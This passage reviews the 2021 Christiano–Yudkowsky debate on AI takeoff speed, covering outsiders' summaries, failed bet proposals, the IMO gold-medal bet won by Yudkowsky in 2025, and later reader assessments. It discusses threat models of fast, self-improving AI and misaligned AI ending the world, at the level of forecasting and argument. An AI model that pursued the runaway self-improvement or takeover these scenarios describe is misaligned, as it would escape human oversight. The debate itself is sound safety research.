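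This is the most useful diagnosis in the thread. It implies that the speakers should have argued about the regularity itself instead of individual scenarios. They had done so to some extent, using chimpanzees, nuclear piles and the history of engineering as evidence. But these examples all came from outside AI, so each speaker could say that the other's were the wrong kind.

Vaniver used a similar idea to explain why the debaters had found so little to bet on. It is easy to predict that the number of apples sold will equal the number bought, but much harder to predict their price. A forecaster who works with regularities like the first may know something important about the market and still be unable to predict next year's price. Codex's revenue and Nvidia's share price are hard to predict in the same way. This explanation is kinder to Yudkowsky than the suggestion that he was avoiding bets,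 and it fits what he said on 14 September about lacking a rival forecast, but it doesn't show that his regularities are true.

Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky differed moderately in how they think about the future and greatly in how they talk about it, because they have different skills, tastes and ideas about the standards a discussion should meet. He was answering Vaniver's question about why Yudkowsky sounds so unlike other people, which is narrower than the question of why the two men disagree. He also said he was somewhat sceptical of Yudkowsky's way of thinking and felt Yudkowsky was overselling it, which had drawn him into the debate.

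Differences in style can explain why it took two hours to discover that Yudkowsky expected regulation to block profitable AI products, but not why the two men still disagreed about thresholds once they understood each other on that point.

### Summaries by outsiders

Readers who wanted the argument without the misunderstandings needed someone else's summary of the logs. Bensinger's page for the series linked to short summaries of every post, but in the question thread he called his own effort extremely cursory and hoped that others would do better. He preferred detailed summaries of part of the debate to shallow summaries of all of it. He also wanted writers to focus on their own views, including their objections and what had changed their minds, rather than aim for maximum objectivity.

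That advice suits a debate whose speakers disagree about what their disagreement is, because a neutral summary tends to repeat the confusion. Its drawback is that readers learn the summariser's opinion along with the speakers', as they did from Alexander's essay. Another participant in the thread thought a summary should also cover the many fundamental points about alignment on which the speakers agreed. Kokotajlo posted a link to a site for making cartoon courtroom scenes, describing it as a "heavily condensed" version of the takeoff argument.

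The wiki page on the MIRI conversations is close to what Bensinger asked for, since it has separate columns for each log's content and the reader's own thoughts. Its entry for the 14 September takeoff transcript is blank. The reader did finish the log in which Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss AI capabilities, but found it frustrating because it jumped between topics and spent too long on principles of reasoning. The reader also found it hard to see where Ngo's questions were leading, because he often asked them without stating his own opinion. The reader thought Soares had moderated well but wished he had been much firmer.

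Even so, the reader came away with two cruxes, crediting Soares with raising both. One is whether AI that isn't yet "scary" could be used to end the period of greatest danger. The other is whether there will be a fairly long stretch in which AI is powerful but not yet scary, so that people can study it and learn to align what comes next. The second is close to the takeoff question. According to the reader's summary, Yudkowsky knew of no single principle that rules out five years of dramatic economic growth before the end, but he thought several smaller things would have to go unexpectedly for it to happen.

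Ngo's hopes depended on that stretch of time. In a separate document he argued that AI would take over more and more tasks before anyone built AGI. The wiki's author inferred the rest of his case, which was that clear examples of misaligned AI would appear along the way and convince the American and Chinese governments, which would then stop dangerous work elsewhere. If takeoff is fast, the examples may not appear in time. For Ngo, at least, the speed of takeoff was a crux for how much danger he saw.

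### The distillation essay

In 2022 UC Berkeley held a competition for "distillations", essays that explain difficult research more clearly. The reader who had found Alexander's essay so much clearer than the logs entered a distillation of a later log, in which Christiano, Yudkowsky and several others discuss technology forecasting. The entrant thought the logs were hard to follow partly because they were unfiltered, and partly because the participants tended to talk past one another and had trouble finding cruxes or predictions that would test their views.

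The essay calls the two sides gradualists and catastrophists. "Catastrophist" is an unfortunate name for Yudkowsky's side, since Christiano also thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. But unlike the log, the essay sorts the wandering conversation into three areas where gradualism might hold: the history of technology, the market for startups, and the abilities of individual people.

On startups, Yudkowsky relied on the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, an important truth that hardly anyone knows and that gives those who know it an advantage. He took Christiano's essay to assume that the road to AGI has no such secrets. Christiano hadn't read much Thiel and said he had only a "vibe" of the concept. He himself claimed that technology generally takes a lot of work, and that more people work on a problem when the rewards are larger. The distillation concludes that he would allow for secrets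 but expect fewer of them where competition is intense. This is a fair reading, and it narrows the dispute to how many secrets remain in a field as crowded as AI. Karnofsky remarked that Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans, and that most had achieved much less than they promised.

Yudkowsky's argument about people began with Steve Jobs, who looked hard for a successor with his taste and could offer almost any salary, but by Yudkowsky's account never found one. Human brains are very similar, so if gradualism holds anywhere, it should hold here, and the most remarkable people should have plenty of near-equals, but Yudkowsky thinks they don't. He said he had once bet heavily against this conclusion himself by writing a long series of essays meant to produce people who could go beyond his work on alignment, a project he considered largely a failure.

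Christiano answered that gradualism about people tells us nothing about AI. He suspected that they disagreed about where gradualism applies because they disagreed about the nature of intelligence. Yudkowsky seemed to agree, and they didn't discuss the point much further. A footnote in the essay proposes a drinking game with a shot for every disagreement that ends this way.

This moment came closer to finding the crux than anything else in the logs. Both men accepted that their disagreement was roughly about "the nature of intelligence", but that is a topic, and a crux has to be a claim that someone could come to believe or reject.

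The essay's closing retrospective attributes the difficulty partly to the youth of the field and says that the two worldviews offer few testable predictions that would show which is right. If nobody can say what we would see under each view, we can't learn anything about takeoff from new developments in AI. Its example is DeepMind's Gato, which some LessWrong users called a shock and others found thoroughly underwhelming. Gradualists could describe Gato as a weak version of general intelligence that had arrived before the strong version, as they expected, while their opponents could say that it wasn't general in any sense that mattered.

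The author still found the logs valuable as a guide to why researchers favour such different kinds of work, which had been confusing even after a year of reading about AI safety. One reader called the essay much more digestible than the logs.

Another reader, commenting under the summary, tried to restate Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement. If AI makes research only 10% better, the reader wrote, intelligence goes from 10 to 11, then to 11.1 and 11.11, and never explodes. Someone pointed out that repeated gains of 10% give 10, 11, 12.1 and 13.31, which grow without limit, and the reader admitted the mistake. Either sequence could describe a real process, depending on whether each gain is a tenth of the previous gain or a tenth of the current level. Someone could read a careful summary and still be unsure which Yudkowsky meant, even though the answer determines whether self-improvement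 runs away.

### Shah's newsletter and Yudkowsky's corrections

Shah wrote a newsletter that summarised alignment research. On 6 November 2021 he emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky his draft summary of their debate and asked whether he had misrepresented anything.

Yudkowsky objected to the words "his main argument", as he had in his note to summarisers in the first log, because he had tailored what he said to Ngo's questions. Shah agreed to change the wording but thought readers would want to know what the main argument was. He asked whether this argument was one of several independent reasons for pessimism, so that refuting it would make almost no difference, or the central reason in a form adapted to Ngo, or something Yudkowsky hardly thought about that had just come up.

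Shah's question is central to whether the conversations could find a crux. If Yudkowsky has five independent arguments for a conclusion and each is sufficient alone, then none of them is a crux for him, and a critic could spend months refuting one without changing his mind. The takeoff debate has the same problem, because he offered regulation, hidden abilities, thresholds and self-improvement as separate reasons why no four-year doubling would come first.

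Some of the disagreement over Shah's summary was about single words. Shah had written that Yudkowsky found it plausible, though unlikely, that fairly narrow AI systems could save the world by doing better alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that it was just not plausible. Ngo asked whether he meant that the idea was implausible or that Shah had summarised it badly. Shah explained that he had used the word because Yudkowsky had called the idea one of the "more plausible" miracles. Ngo also didn't want to be described as talking about "narrow" AI. He rejected a sentence saying that such systems couldn't destroy the world because people wouldn't carry out destructive plans, since he thought plenty of people would.

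Shah was an expert who had followed the entire discussion, yet both speakers found mistakes in his summary. Readers with less background had little chance of understanding the debate correctly from the raw logs. But the corrections also show that speakers can improve a summary by checking it. Within two days, Shah had learned which of his phrases misrepresented each speaker, and he later published a revised version.

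In his comments on the debate, Shah stated the disagreement more clearly than either speaker had. He and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to carry out plans with an enormous effect on the world would have to reason about consequences, and that such reasoning was a major source of danger. Shah expected AI to develop this ability smoothly, as shallow rules of thumb gradually became less shallow. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from a large collection of such rules to real planning.

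Shah was writing about alignment, but his claim is very close to a crux for takeoff. If the rules of thumb deepen gradually, a series of slightly worse planners will come before the first excellent one, and Christiano's argument from incentives suggests that companies will build and sell them. If real planning arrives all at once, there may be no valuable intermediate product, and Yudkowsky's thresholds become much more believable. The claim would settle much of the two men's underlying disagreement, but not the doubling test, because regulation could keep output flat even in the gradual case.

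### What became clearer, and to whom

One participant in the March thread wondered what the conversations had been for, since nearly everyone in them seemed to give AI more than a 5% chance of killing everybody, and that was already reason enough to work on global coordination. Shah answered that he had hoped to acquire a new underlying model of how AI works, and that changing his estimate of the danger had not been one of his goals. He said that coming to believe a new model would probably matter more than the rest of his work for a year, particularly if it was Yudkowsky's model, which implies that Shah's research is useless.

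He hadn't come to believe it. He also said he was bad at noticing when his views changed, so he couldn't easily give examples. But he was confident that he had become much better at stating Yudkowsky's position in a way Yudkowsky would accept. That is progress in understanding, and his November summary supports the claim, since Yudkowsky's corrections to it were mostly about particular phrases.

Ordinary readers gained less, judging by the confused comments under the first takeoff log. The wiki and the distillation both name the main disagreements, but each took far more work than most people would put in, and the distillation's author also had Alexander's essay to start from.

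Arnold suggested in the thread that the crux might be whether civilisation generally behaves sensibly. He asked whether AI companies would recognise the danger and whether government intervention would help. Shah thought companies clearly would recognise it, since some already had teams working on it, and that regulation would probably do more good than harm. But he didn't think this was the main disagreement, and again said that the mechanisms of intelligence were far more important.

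The participants therefore had a fairly stable opinion about where the crux was, and Shah's contrast between gradually deepening rules and a sudden change to real planning made it somewhat more specific. But they did not restate the crux so that an observable event could settle it. The contrast leaves open how to recognise real planning, how quickly it would have to appear to count as sudden, and which results on existing systems would favour one side. Shah and Yudkowsky could therefore each interpret the same new model as confirming what he expected.

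Matthew Barnett asked the researchers in the thread how much their work would change if they learned takeoff would be half as fast as they thought. Barnett expected slower growth to bring a lot more oversight, because people would have more time to adjust. Shah said halving the peak rate of economic growth wouldn't affect his actions at all, since everything relevant would have happened well before the peak. He would change his plans only if growth never became explosive. In that case he would try to work out how the world had moved slowly despite there being so much money to be made, and use the same methods to get more oversight of AI. His answer covers only the peak, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky had been arguing about the years leading up to it.

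## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky gave clearly different probabilities to an AI winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard. The two never found an observable event that would settle their disagreement about the nature of intelligence.

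### Failed proposals

After the session of 14 September 2021 ended without a bet, Christiano kept asking for one. In a follow-up with colleagues a week later, he wished that Yudkowsky's view "would translate into some before-end-of-days prediction" about how AI would differ from other technologies.

On 3 November Yudkowsky thought he had found evidence that made a bet unnecessary. A new program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. If the result was real, he said, it looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of present-day AI. The log by Christiano and Yudkowsky shows his case weakening over the following days. Gwern estimated that the program needed about a quarter as much play as its predecessor. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain would not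 be unusual. DeepMind then published similar work of its own, so a small group hadn't really overtaken it. On 26 November Yudkowsky agreed that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", a little credibility for having expected what happened.

Yudkowsky added that even if progress is jerky, most weeks will look smooth, so if their forecasts were scored, Christiano would steadily collect small points and Yudkowsky would win them back once every year or two. This is a sensible way to compare the two views, but it requires a long list of forecasts, which they never had.

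Christiano offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky chose, preferably in AI. Yudkowsky said he couldn't think of one about which Christiano would have strong opinions. Whenever he tried, he heard that the world in 2021 was too unlike the conditions Christiano's theory described. He asked whether, in 2024, he could hire an artist who spoke no English and converse almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was real-time translation about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual typist, with Google providing most of it for free. Yudkowsky also expected that nobody would make much money from it, so they had no bet. Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having fully self-driving cars in 2024, and Yudkowsky didn't give a probability of his own. They then argued about whether a human brain in an elephant's body would beat an elephant. Yudkowsky found it more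 productive to disagree about the past than about the future, but disagreeing about the past gave them nothing to bet on.

Yudkowsky later listed three things he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, world output doubling in four years before the end, and $10 trillion being spent on training one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much. He also thought the danger from misaligned AI would have become critical before anyone spent $10 trillion on a single model. He would have bet on milder versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion.

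He offered a concrete bet on growth, giving a 25% chance to four consecutive years before 2045 with real growth above 10% a year, provided that both men agreed the cause was automation and not, say, recovery from a pandemic. Four such years would raise output by at least 46%, well short of the doubling in Christiano's own test. But Yudkowsky could hardly win this bet before 2045 unless the world was ending. Christiano proposed to concede if the world seemed likely to end before four such years could pass, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that paying out at that point was unsatisfying.

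### The terms

The olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. The score needed for gold varies with the difficulty of the problems. Gold usually takes five complete solutions, but sometimes only four.

Christiano and Yudkowsky took their conditions from the *IMO Grand Challenge*, a proposal for testing AI on the contest. It gives an AI the same time as a human competitor, with no limit on computing power and no partial credit. It also requires developers to release the AI as open-source software before the contest begins. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was a foolish obstacle and Christiano didn't care about it, so they dropped it.

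Christiano, who had competed at the IMO in 2008, at first thought that an AI winning gold by 2025 was out of reach, and put the probability at 4%. He then went through the exams from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive automated prover would do. Success looked unlikely on four of the ten exams and tough but possible on another four, and he could imagine it on the other two. He had also forgotten how often solving four problems was enough for gold. He raised his probability of gold to 8% and kept 4% for the stricter claim that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on the question, said at least 16%.

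Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* recorded both forecasts in February 2022. They covered any contest from 2022 to 2025 and any AI built before that contest. The two men staked credibility rather than money. Christiano encouraged Yudkowsky to name a higher figure so that he could earn more credibility if he was right, and afterwards treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

To avoid arguments later, Christiano also specified which problem would count as the hardest. It would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, it would be problem 3. Combinatorics problems are about counting and arranging things, and the difficult ones often need an idea devised for that particular problem. Christiano was most confident that machines would fail at those.

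Two commenters disputed the 4%, one because it seemed too low and the other because it seemed too high. The first thought the "hardest" problem might be easier for an AI than winning gold, because the organisers choose problems that are hard for people. A program may need only one line to solve an inequality that defeats most contestants. Christiano partly agreed. He saw perhaps a 10% chance that such an inequality would be the hardest problem in one of four contests, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it, which alone gave 5%.

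The other commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, thought winning gold would be far easier for an AI than solving the hardest problem. The juror thought existing methods could probably solve most olympiad geometry, and that some kinds of algebra and number theory were suited to a purpose-built program. On the 2015 paper, the juror wrote, an AI might score 35 points by solving the first five problems yet be nowhere near able to solve the sixth, a combinatorics problem.

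### What a win was worth

Suppose a reader trusts the two men equally at first, then multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to what happened. The change in their relative weight, in bits, is:

gold: log₂(16 / 8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(92 / 84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

The prizes are unequal because both men thought gold unlikely. A forecaster who gave gold an 8% chance should lose more if it happens than one who gave it 16% should lose if it doesn't. At these odds, it would take about eight results without a gold to offset one gold.

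The bet was also small, even though Yudkowsky and Christiano had spent months looking for a disagreement. Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits by his own probabilities (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13), and Christiano about 0.04 bits by his (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1).

Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, readers should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. One commenter thought this far too strong, given how little effort either man had put into the question, and would have used a factor of 1.05 for a Yudkowsky win and 1.005 for a Christiano win. If Yudkowsky won, a reader who started at 50% for Yudkowsky would end at 51% under the commenter's rule and 67% under Christiano's.

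Christiano defended the arithmetic but not the advice. He said the factor of two was right for someone who treats each man only as a source of forecasts. But readers had other evidence about both men, and it wasn't independent of this result. They also wanted to know whose model of AI was right, whereas the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking. Christiano moved the sentence to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way. In his essay, Alexander also advised updating only a little towards Yudkowsky if an AI won.

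Yudkowsky's forecast also wasn't distinctive, which is a further reason for caution. One commenter said they would take his side for different reasons, and believed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. Another put the chance of gold at 30%. A play-money market on the question stood at 58% until a trader who thought this absurdly high pushed it down to 40%. Christiano was uneasy about this and would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position, though he guessed that most AI academics would side with him. Plenty of people with no theory of sudden takeoff could have made the winning forecast, so a win is weak evidence for the theory.

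### Silver in 2024

In April 2024 a commenter thought Yudkowsky was on track to win the bet because a program had solved 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. Geometry was the part of the olympiad Christiano had expected machines to solve.

A more serious attempt came that July, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Christiano had said that he would give Yudkowsky no credit for silver or bronze, which he considered much more likely than gold. The systems also exceeded the time limit. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI achieves silver medal standard*, one reader pointed out that the systems had taken up to three days on some problems, but expected their speed to improve quickly.

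The programmer Simon Willison contrasted Google's 2024 systems, for which people had translated the problems into formal mathematical language, with the single model Google used a year later, in 2025, which had no tools or internet access.

| | Google, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Time | up to three days for a problem | 4.5 hours a day | 4.5 hours a day |
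| Input | hand-translated problems | official text | official text |
| Standard reached | silver | gold | gold |

### Gold in 2025

People tracked the bet through Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve to Yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025, traders argued about whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 paper, as long as it had never seen the problems. Christiano said he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

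Shortly before that contest he set out in detail when he would concede. The AI could write its proofs in a formal system or in ordinary language. Its developers had to build it before 15 July 2025, and it had to work within four and a half hours a day. They could grade its proofs themselves if their conclusion looked defensible. They couldn't run a hundred separate attempts and report the one that won, but the AI could produce many candidate proofs and select one to submit.

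The deadline remained ambiguous because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025". Christiano preferred the stricter version, since a late attempt at published problems would raise doubts about whether the developers had adjusted their system after seeing them. He would have put the probability at 10% under the looser version. The July results made the difference irrelevant.

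OpenAI announced its score on 19 July and Google followed on 21 July, both within a week of the exams. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded each proof until they agreed unanimously. Both systems scored exactly 35, the cutoff for gold.

Several LessWrong readers distrusted OpenAI's grading of its own work, and the company disclosed little about how many attempts its model had made in parallel. Google's result doesn't raise the same doubt about grading, because the olympiad's own coordinators graded its proofs. Google's model also explored several solutions at once, but Christiano's terms permitted that. Google had given the model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints about olympiad questions, much as human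 contestants prepare.

The market price had passed 80% earlier in 2025, then fell to about 45% as the contest approached. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Christiano confirmed that an AI had met the terms, and Manifold resolved the market to Yes.

Even before the contest, Christiano had tried to explain the error in his forecast. He thought people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which they disagreed most. Christiano had raised his estimate within a week in 2021 without seeing any new AI, so that part of the error was unrelated to forecasting AI. But he also said that public progress in AI mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

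Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, was also surprised. In 2021, he had predicted that AI would score 30% in July 2025 on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems. He had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### The hardest problem

The outcome Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen. No AI came near a medal in 2022 or 2023. In 2024 problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so under his rule problem 3 counted as the hardest, and Google's systems failed to solve it. They did solve problem 6, which was very hard by human standards. Christiano had said he would rather choose the hardest problem after seeing the exam. Under that approach the 2024 result might have been disputed, but the solution still would not have counted because of the three-day running time.

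In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics. Neither exception applies, so the rule picks problem 6, the one problem that both systems with gold-medal scores missed.

The 2025 result also matches the juror's description of the 2015 paper, with 35 points from the first five problems and no solution to the sixth, a combinatorics problem. But the juror had imagined a program built for olympiads, and OpenAI described its model as a general one.

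Christiano gets some credit for saying which problems AI would take longest to solve, but no points in the bet, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained log₂(96 / 92), or about 0.06 bits. Christiano had also said in advance that if an AI won gold in some years without solving the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction as for an outright win, but somewhat less.

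### Whether gold was news

In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (7 August 2025), the research organisation Epoch AI argued that the contest had revealed very little. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who put the five solved problems between 5 and 25 (easy to medium for an olympiad) and the unsolved one at 50 ("brutal"). Only one other exam since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems had reached 50.

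AI systems could already solve the easier kind of problem. In May, Google had reported that an earlier version of its model solved an American olympiad problem rated 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 when given four tries. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 paper had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so the new models had no chance to match AlphaProof.

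Epoch AI also read the proofs. On problem 1, a person can see that removing a line along one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this. The obvious approach worked on most of the other solved problems. Problem 6 required creativity, abstraction and a long proof, and no model found even the right answer. Epoch AI thought the real achievement was reliability, because each system submitted one proof per problem and produced five without a logical gap.

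This is a good argument about what changed between May and July 2025. It is a much weaker argument against Yudkowsky's win, because the bet was about what AI would be able to do more than three years after Christiano's post, and whether the ability appeared in May or July makes no difference. But the unusual exam did affect the score. The same models might have missed gold on an exam with two hard problems and a cutoff above 28. Christiano was lucky too, because the models might have solved a problem 6 rated 40, and his 4% claim would then have failed.

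Readers on LessWrong had a similar argument. One wrote that the result was obviously going to happen and that nobody who had been paying attention should change their views because of it. Another pointed out that the market was at about 40% just before. The first reader replied that it had been at 85% earlier in the year, and that a few months' difference didn't matter much to them. That is reasonable for someone who expected gold in 2025 or 2026, but Christiano had given it an 8% chance.

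Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* advised readers to look for creative problem-solving and ignore the colour of the medal. An unreleased OpenAI model provided stronger evidence than any medal in October 2026, when it solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

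### What gold says about takeoff

Christiano had written that a gold medal for an AI might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.3. Combined with his 8% probability of gold, it implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be fast and about a 6% chance otherwise.

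His reason was that a gold medal would suggest takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on gradual progress in machine learning. Little money had gone into theorem proving, so if a determined team could suddenly make it work, other abilities might also be achievable as soon as somebody tried.

The gold-medal results fit this only in part. OpenAI credited new techniques, and one of its researchers said that few people had believed in the idea behind them. But the company said that it had done very little work specific to the olympiad, and that the techniques came from its general effort to train reasoning models. By 2025 this was among the most heavily funded research in the world. Google got the same score at the same contest, and a weaker, slower system had won silver the year before. Christiano had said that important technologies develop this way, with a slightly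 worse version coming first and the leading developers at about the same level. Epoch AI's evidence that the July result was a small step also fits his view.

Yudkowsky's supporters can fairly answer that the path looks smooth only in hindsight. Almost nobody predicted it in 2021, and Christiano, the firmest believer in smooth progress, gave its next point an 8% chance. A commenter under the November 2021 log had raised a related objection, that Christiano expected jumps in fields where few people work and smooth progress where many do, so his prediction depends on how one defines a field. Olympiad mathematics was a neglected field in 2021, but by 2025 it was one application of a crowded one. Christiano had at least said beforehand that the bet would bear little on his views about crowded fields, so he didn't invent that excuse after losing.

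The result is therefore decent evidence that AI was advancing faster than Christiano expected, but weak evidence about whether it will advance abruptly. His increase in the probability of transformative AI by 2040 looks justified, but his increase for fast takeoff looks too large because he assumed that gold would come from a neglected area of the field.

Some readers could no longer connect the bet to the original dispute. "I've lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were", one wrote under Christiano's post. Another recalled that people tended to confuse slow progress towards powerful AI with a smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. The bet can cause the same confusion because it was about how soon an AI would pass a fixed mark, and an AI can pass a mark early by improving steadily but faster than anyone expected. Christiano granted much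 of this when he posted the bet, writing that many other questions would bear more directly on continuity, investment and trends, but that he and Yudkowsky hadn't managed to find a disagreement on any of them.

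## Readers who graded the debate years later

In the summer of 2025, a Twitter user wrote that one of Yudkowsky's best-known charts was completely wrong. The chart ranks minds along a line and puts the "village idiot" and Einstein at almost the same point, with a vast range of possible intelligence above them. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the two, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he pointed out that AI had covered that distance in less than 7% of its 75-year history, and that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the subject, apparently the olympiad bet.

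Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shared the remark in a short LessWrong post. He had long considered the chart the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about AI, and he complained that they had never publicly addressed it. In the comments, readers began grading the old arguments about takeoff, including the 2021 debate.

### What Yudkowsky admitted

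Adam Scholl, a commenter, asked what evidence Shlegeris had in mind. Scholl remembered the chart's point as being that one can infer little about how much intelligence is possible from the differences between familiar minds, and he said nothing since had refuted that. Shlegeris agreed and said he had been sloppy. He had taken Yudkowsky to be admitting a mistake about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next.

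Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. He agreed that the mistake was about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". He hadn't been talking about abilities beyond Einstein's, and he conceded nothing about them or about what happens once AI can improve itself.

Seven per cent of 75 years is about five years. Yudkowsky also suggested that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. By that count, AI had been crossing the gap for about a year and hadn't finished. One commenter defended the chart in the same way, noting that the best available language models barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two systems had reached gold at the olympiad. The commenter thought the chart would look very good if AI got to Einstein's level within another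 couple of years.

The admission still matters for the takeoff debate because Yudkowsky had argued on 14 September 2021 that AI mediocre at improving itself might come only a month before AI that was great at it. If AI needs years to cross a range he once considered tiny, it might need years for that step too. However, the chart conflates differences in design with differences in performance. Yudkowsky's own example of Steve Jobs, who couldn't find a successor, depends on very similar brains having very different abilities. AI has to cross the gap in performance, which can be large even when the gap in design is small. One commenter thought the chart's axis label, "intelligence", had aged worst.

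Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, blamed the delay on companies training language models to imitate human text. The internet has plenty of ordinary thinking to imitate, he argued, but nobody has a comparable collection of brilliant thinking, so a model reaches roughly human level quickly and then improves only as fast as people find new methods. Ruthenis still expected something like the chart to come true once somebody built a real AGI, which he didn't think current models were.

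Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, saw no such slowdown. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. It had kept rising steadily, if anything slightly faster, after companies stopped relying mainly on ever larger training runs on text. Ruthenis replied that he was talking about a single training run, in which a model goes from random numbers to human level in months. In the foom scenario, the same run would continue to superintelligence without years of human research in between.

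A third commenter suspected that Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed about the rates but were looking at different spans of time. That seems to me to describe the exchange correctly, and it helps in grading the debate.

Christiano's prediction was about year-to-year progress, which is what customers and governments experience, and that progress has been smooth. It is still an open question whether one training run could take an AI far past human level.

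Another reader defended the chart by arguing that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with an enormous amount of knowledge, so their slow climb through the human range is a poor measure of the distance between an idiot and a genius. The reader's evidence was that people learn much more from few examples. A person improves far more over 1,000 games of Go than a program does. A critic answered that nobody had tried hard to make programs learn from fewer games, because a program can easily play more games against itself. The critic added that larger networks need fewer examples, and that game-playing networks are about 100 times smaller than language models, which are themselves 10 to 100 times smaller than a human brain. The comparison is therefore between a brain and a network 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and can't show that AI lacks some special ingredient.

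### A mild lead for Christiano

One participant in the thread wanted people to use language models to help grade MIRI's old predictions and those of people who had disagreed. The participant had just reread part of the 14 September log and quickly judged that "Paul looks mildly better than Eliezer". Christiano had expected larger effects, revenue and investment before AGI, which the world seemed on track for. He had also expected coding to improve more smoothly. He seemed to have been wrong about Nvidia, though he had mentioned it only as an aside, and Yudkowsky had won the olympiad bet. The participant found the rest hard to score, partly because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

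This grade comes from a partial rereading, but a passage the participant didn't mention in the log of Yudkowsky and Christiano's exchange supports it. Yudkowsky invents a character called Simplicio to speak for the gradualists. Simplicio suggests that five years before AGI, somebody might build another kind of AI that doesn't work like a human and has a big economic impact but can't improve itself. Yudkowsky, writing as himself, asks what kind of AI that would be and why anyone should bother with such an oddly specific scenario.

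Language models turned out to be a large part of the answer. They contain more knowledge than any person, fail at some things people find easy, and were in wide commercial use for years without setting off a runaway process. Simplicio was only half right, though, because they haven't doubled the world economy. Yudkowsky had also conceded in the same log that things other than human-like minds might "hang around for a few years", and said that if GPT-3 counted, those years had already begun. But he thought this changed nothing, while Christiano had based his forecast on it.

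A more thorough grading needs forecasts written to be graded, and the 2021 logs contain very few. The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, describes the coming years in dated steps, and in February 2026 the forecaster Eli Lifland published a grading of its 2025 predictions on LessWrong.

### Whether takeoff has begun

Scholl doubted that anyone could grade the takeoff debate yet, because it had mostly been about how fast things would move once AI was far more advanced than it was in 2025. He wrote that takeoff hadn't started by the doubling test, since world output had not doubled in four years or in one, and AI had no discernible effect on it.

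Another commenter thought takeoff had begun under conditions nobody had modelled. People used to define takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence, but programs that aren't AGI could now do things most people had assumed would require AGI, and were already speeding up programming and mathematics.

The next commenter argued that this counted against Christiano. Christiano had claimed in his essay that an AI able to produce growth of, say, 50% a year would come years before an incredibly powerful one, which would therefore arrive in a world already full of "crazy stuff". The commenter said the world of 2025 was clearly not like that. So if takeoff had begun or superintelligence was only a few years away, neither of which the commenter expected, this was the kind of takeoff Christiano would call fast.

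Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output starts in January 2029, and output grows by 3.5% in both 2025 and 2026. For Christiano to win his own test, a four-year doubling would have to finish first, which would require output to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy by the end of this decade should therefore expect him to lose, however smoothly the AI itself improved. A commenter made a similar point in 2021, claiming that everyone agreed a world with less than ten years left would look more like Yudkowsky's.

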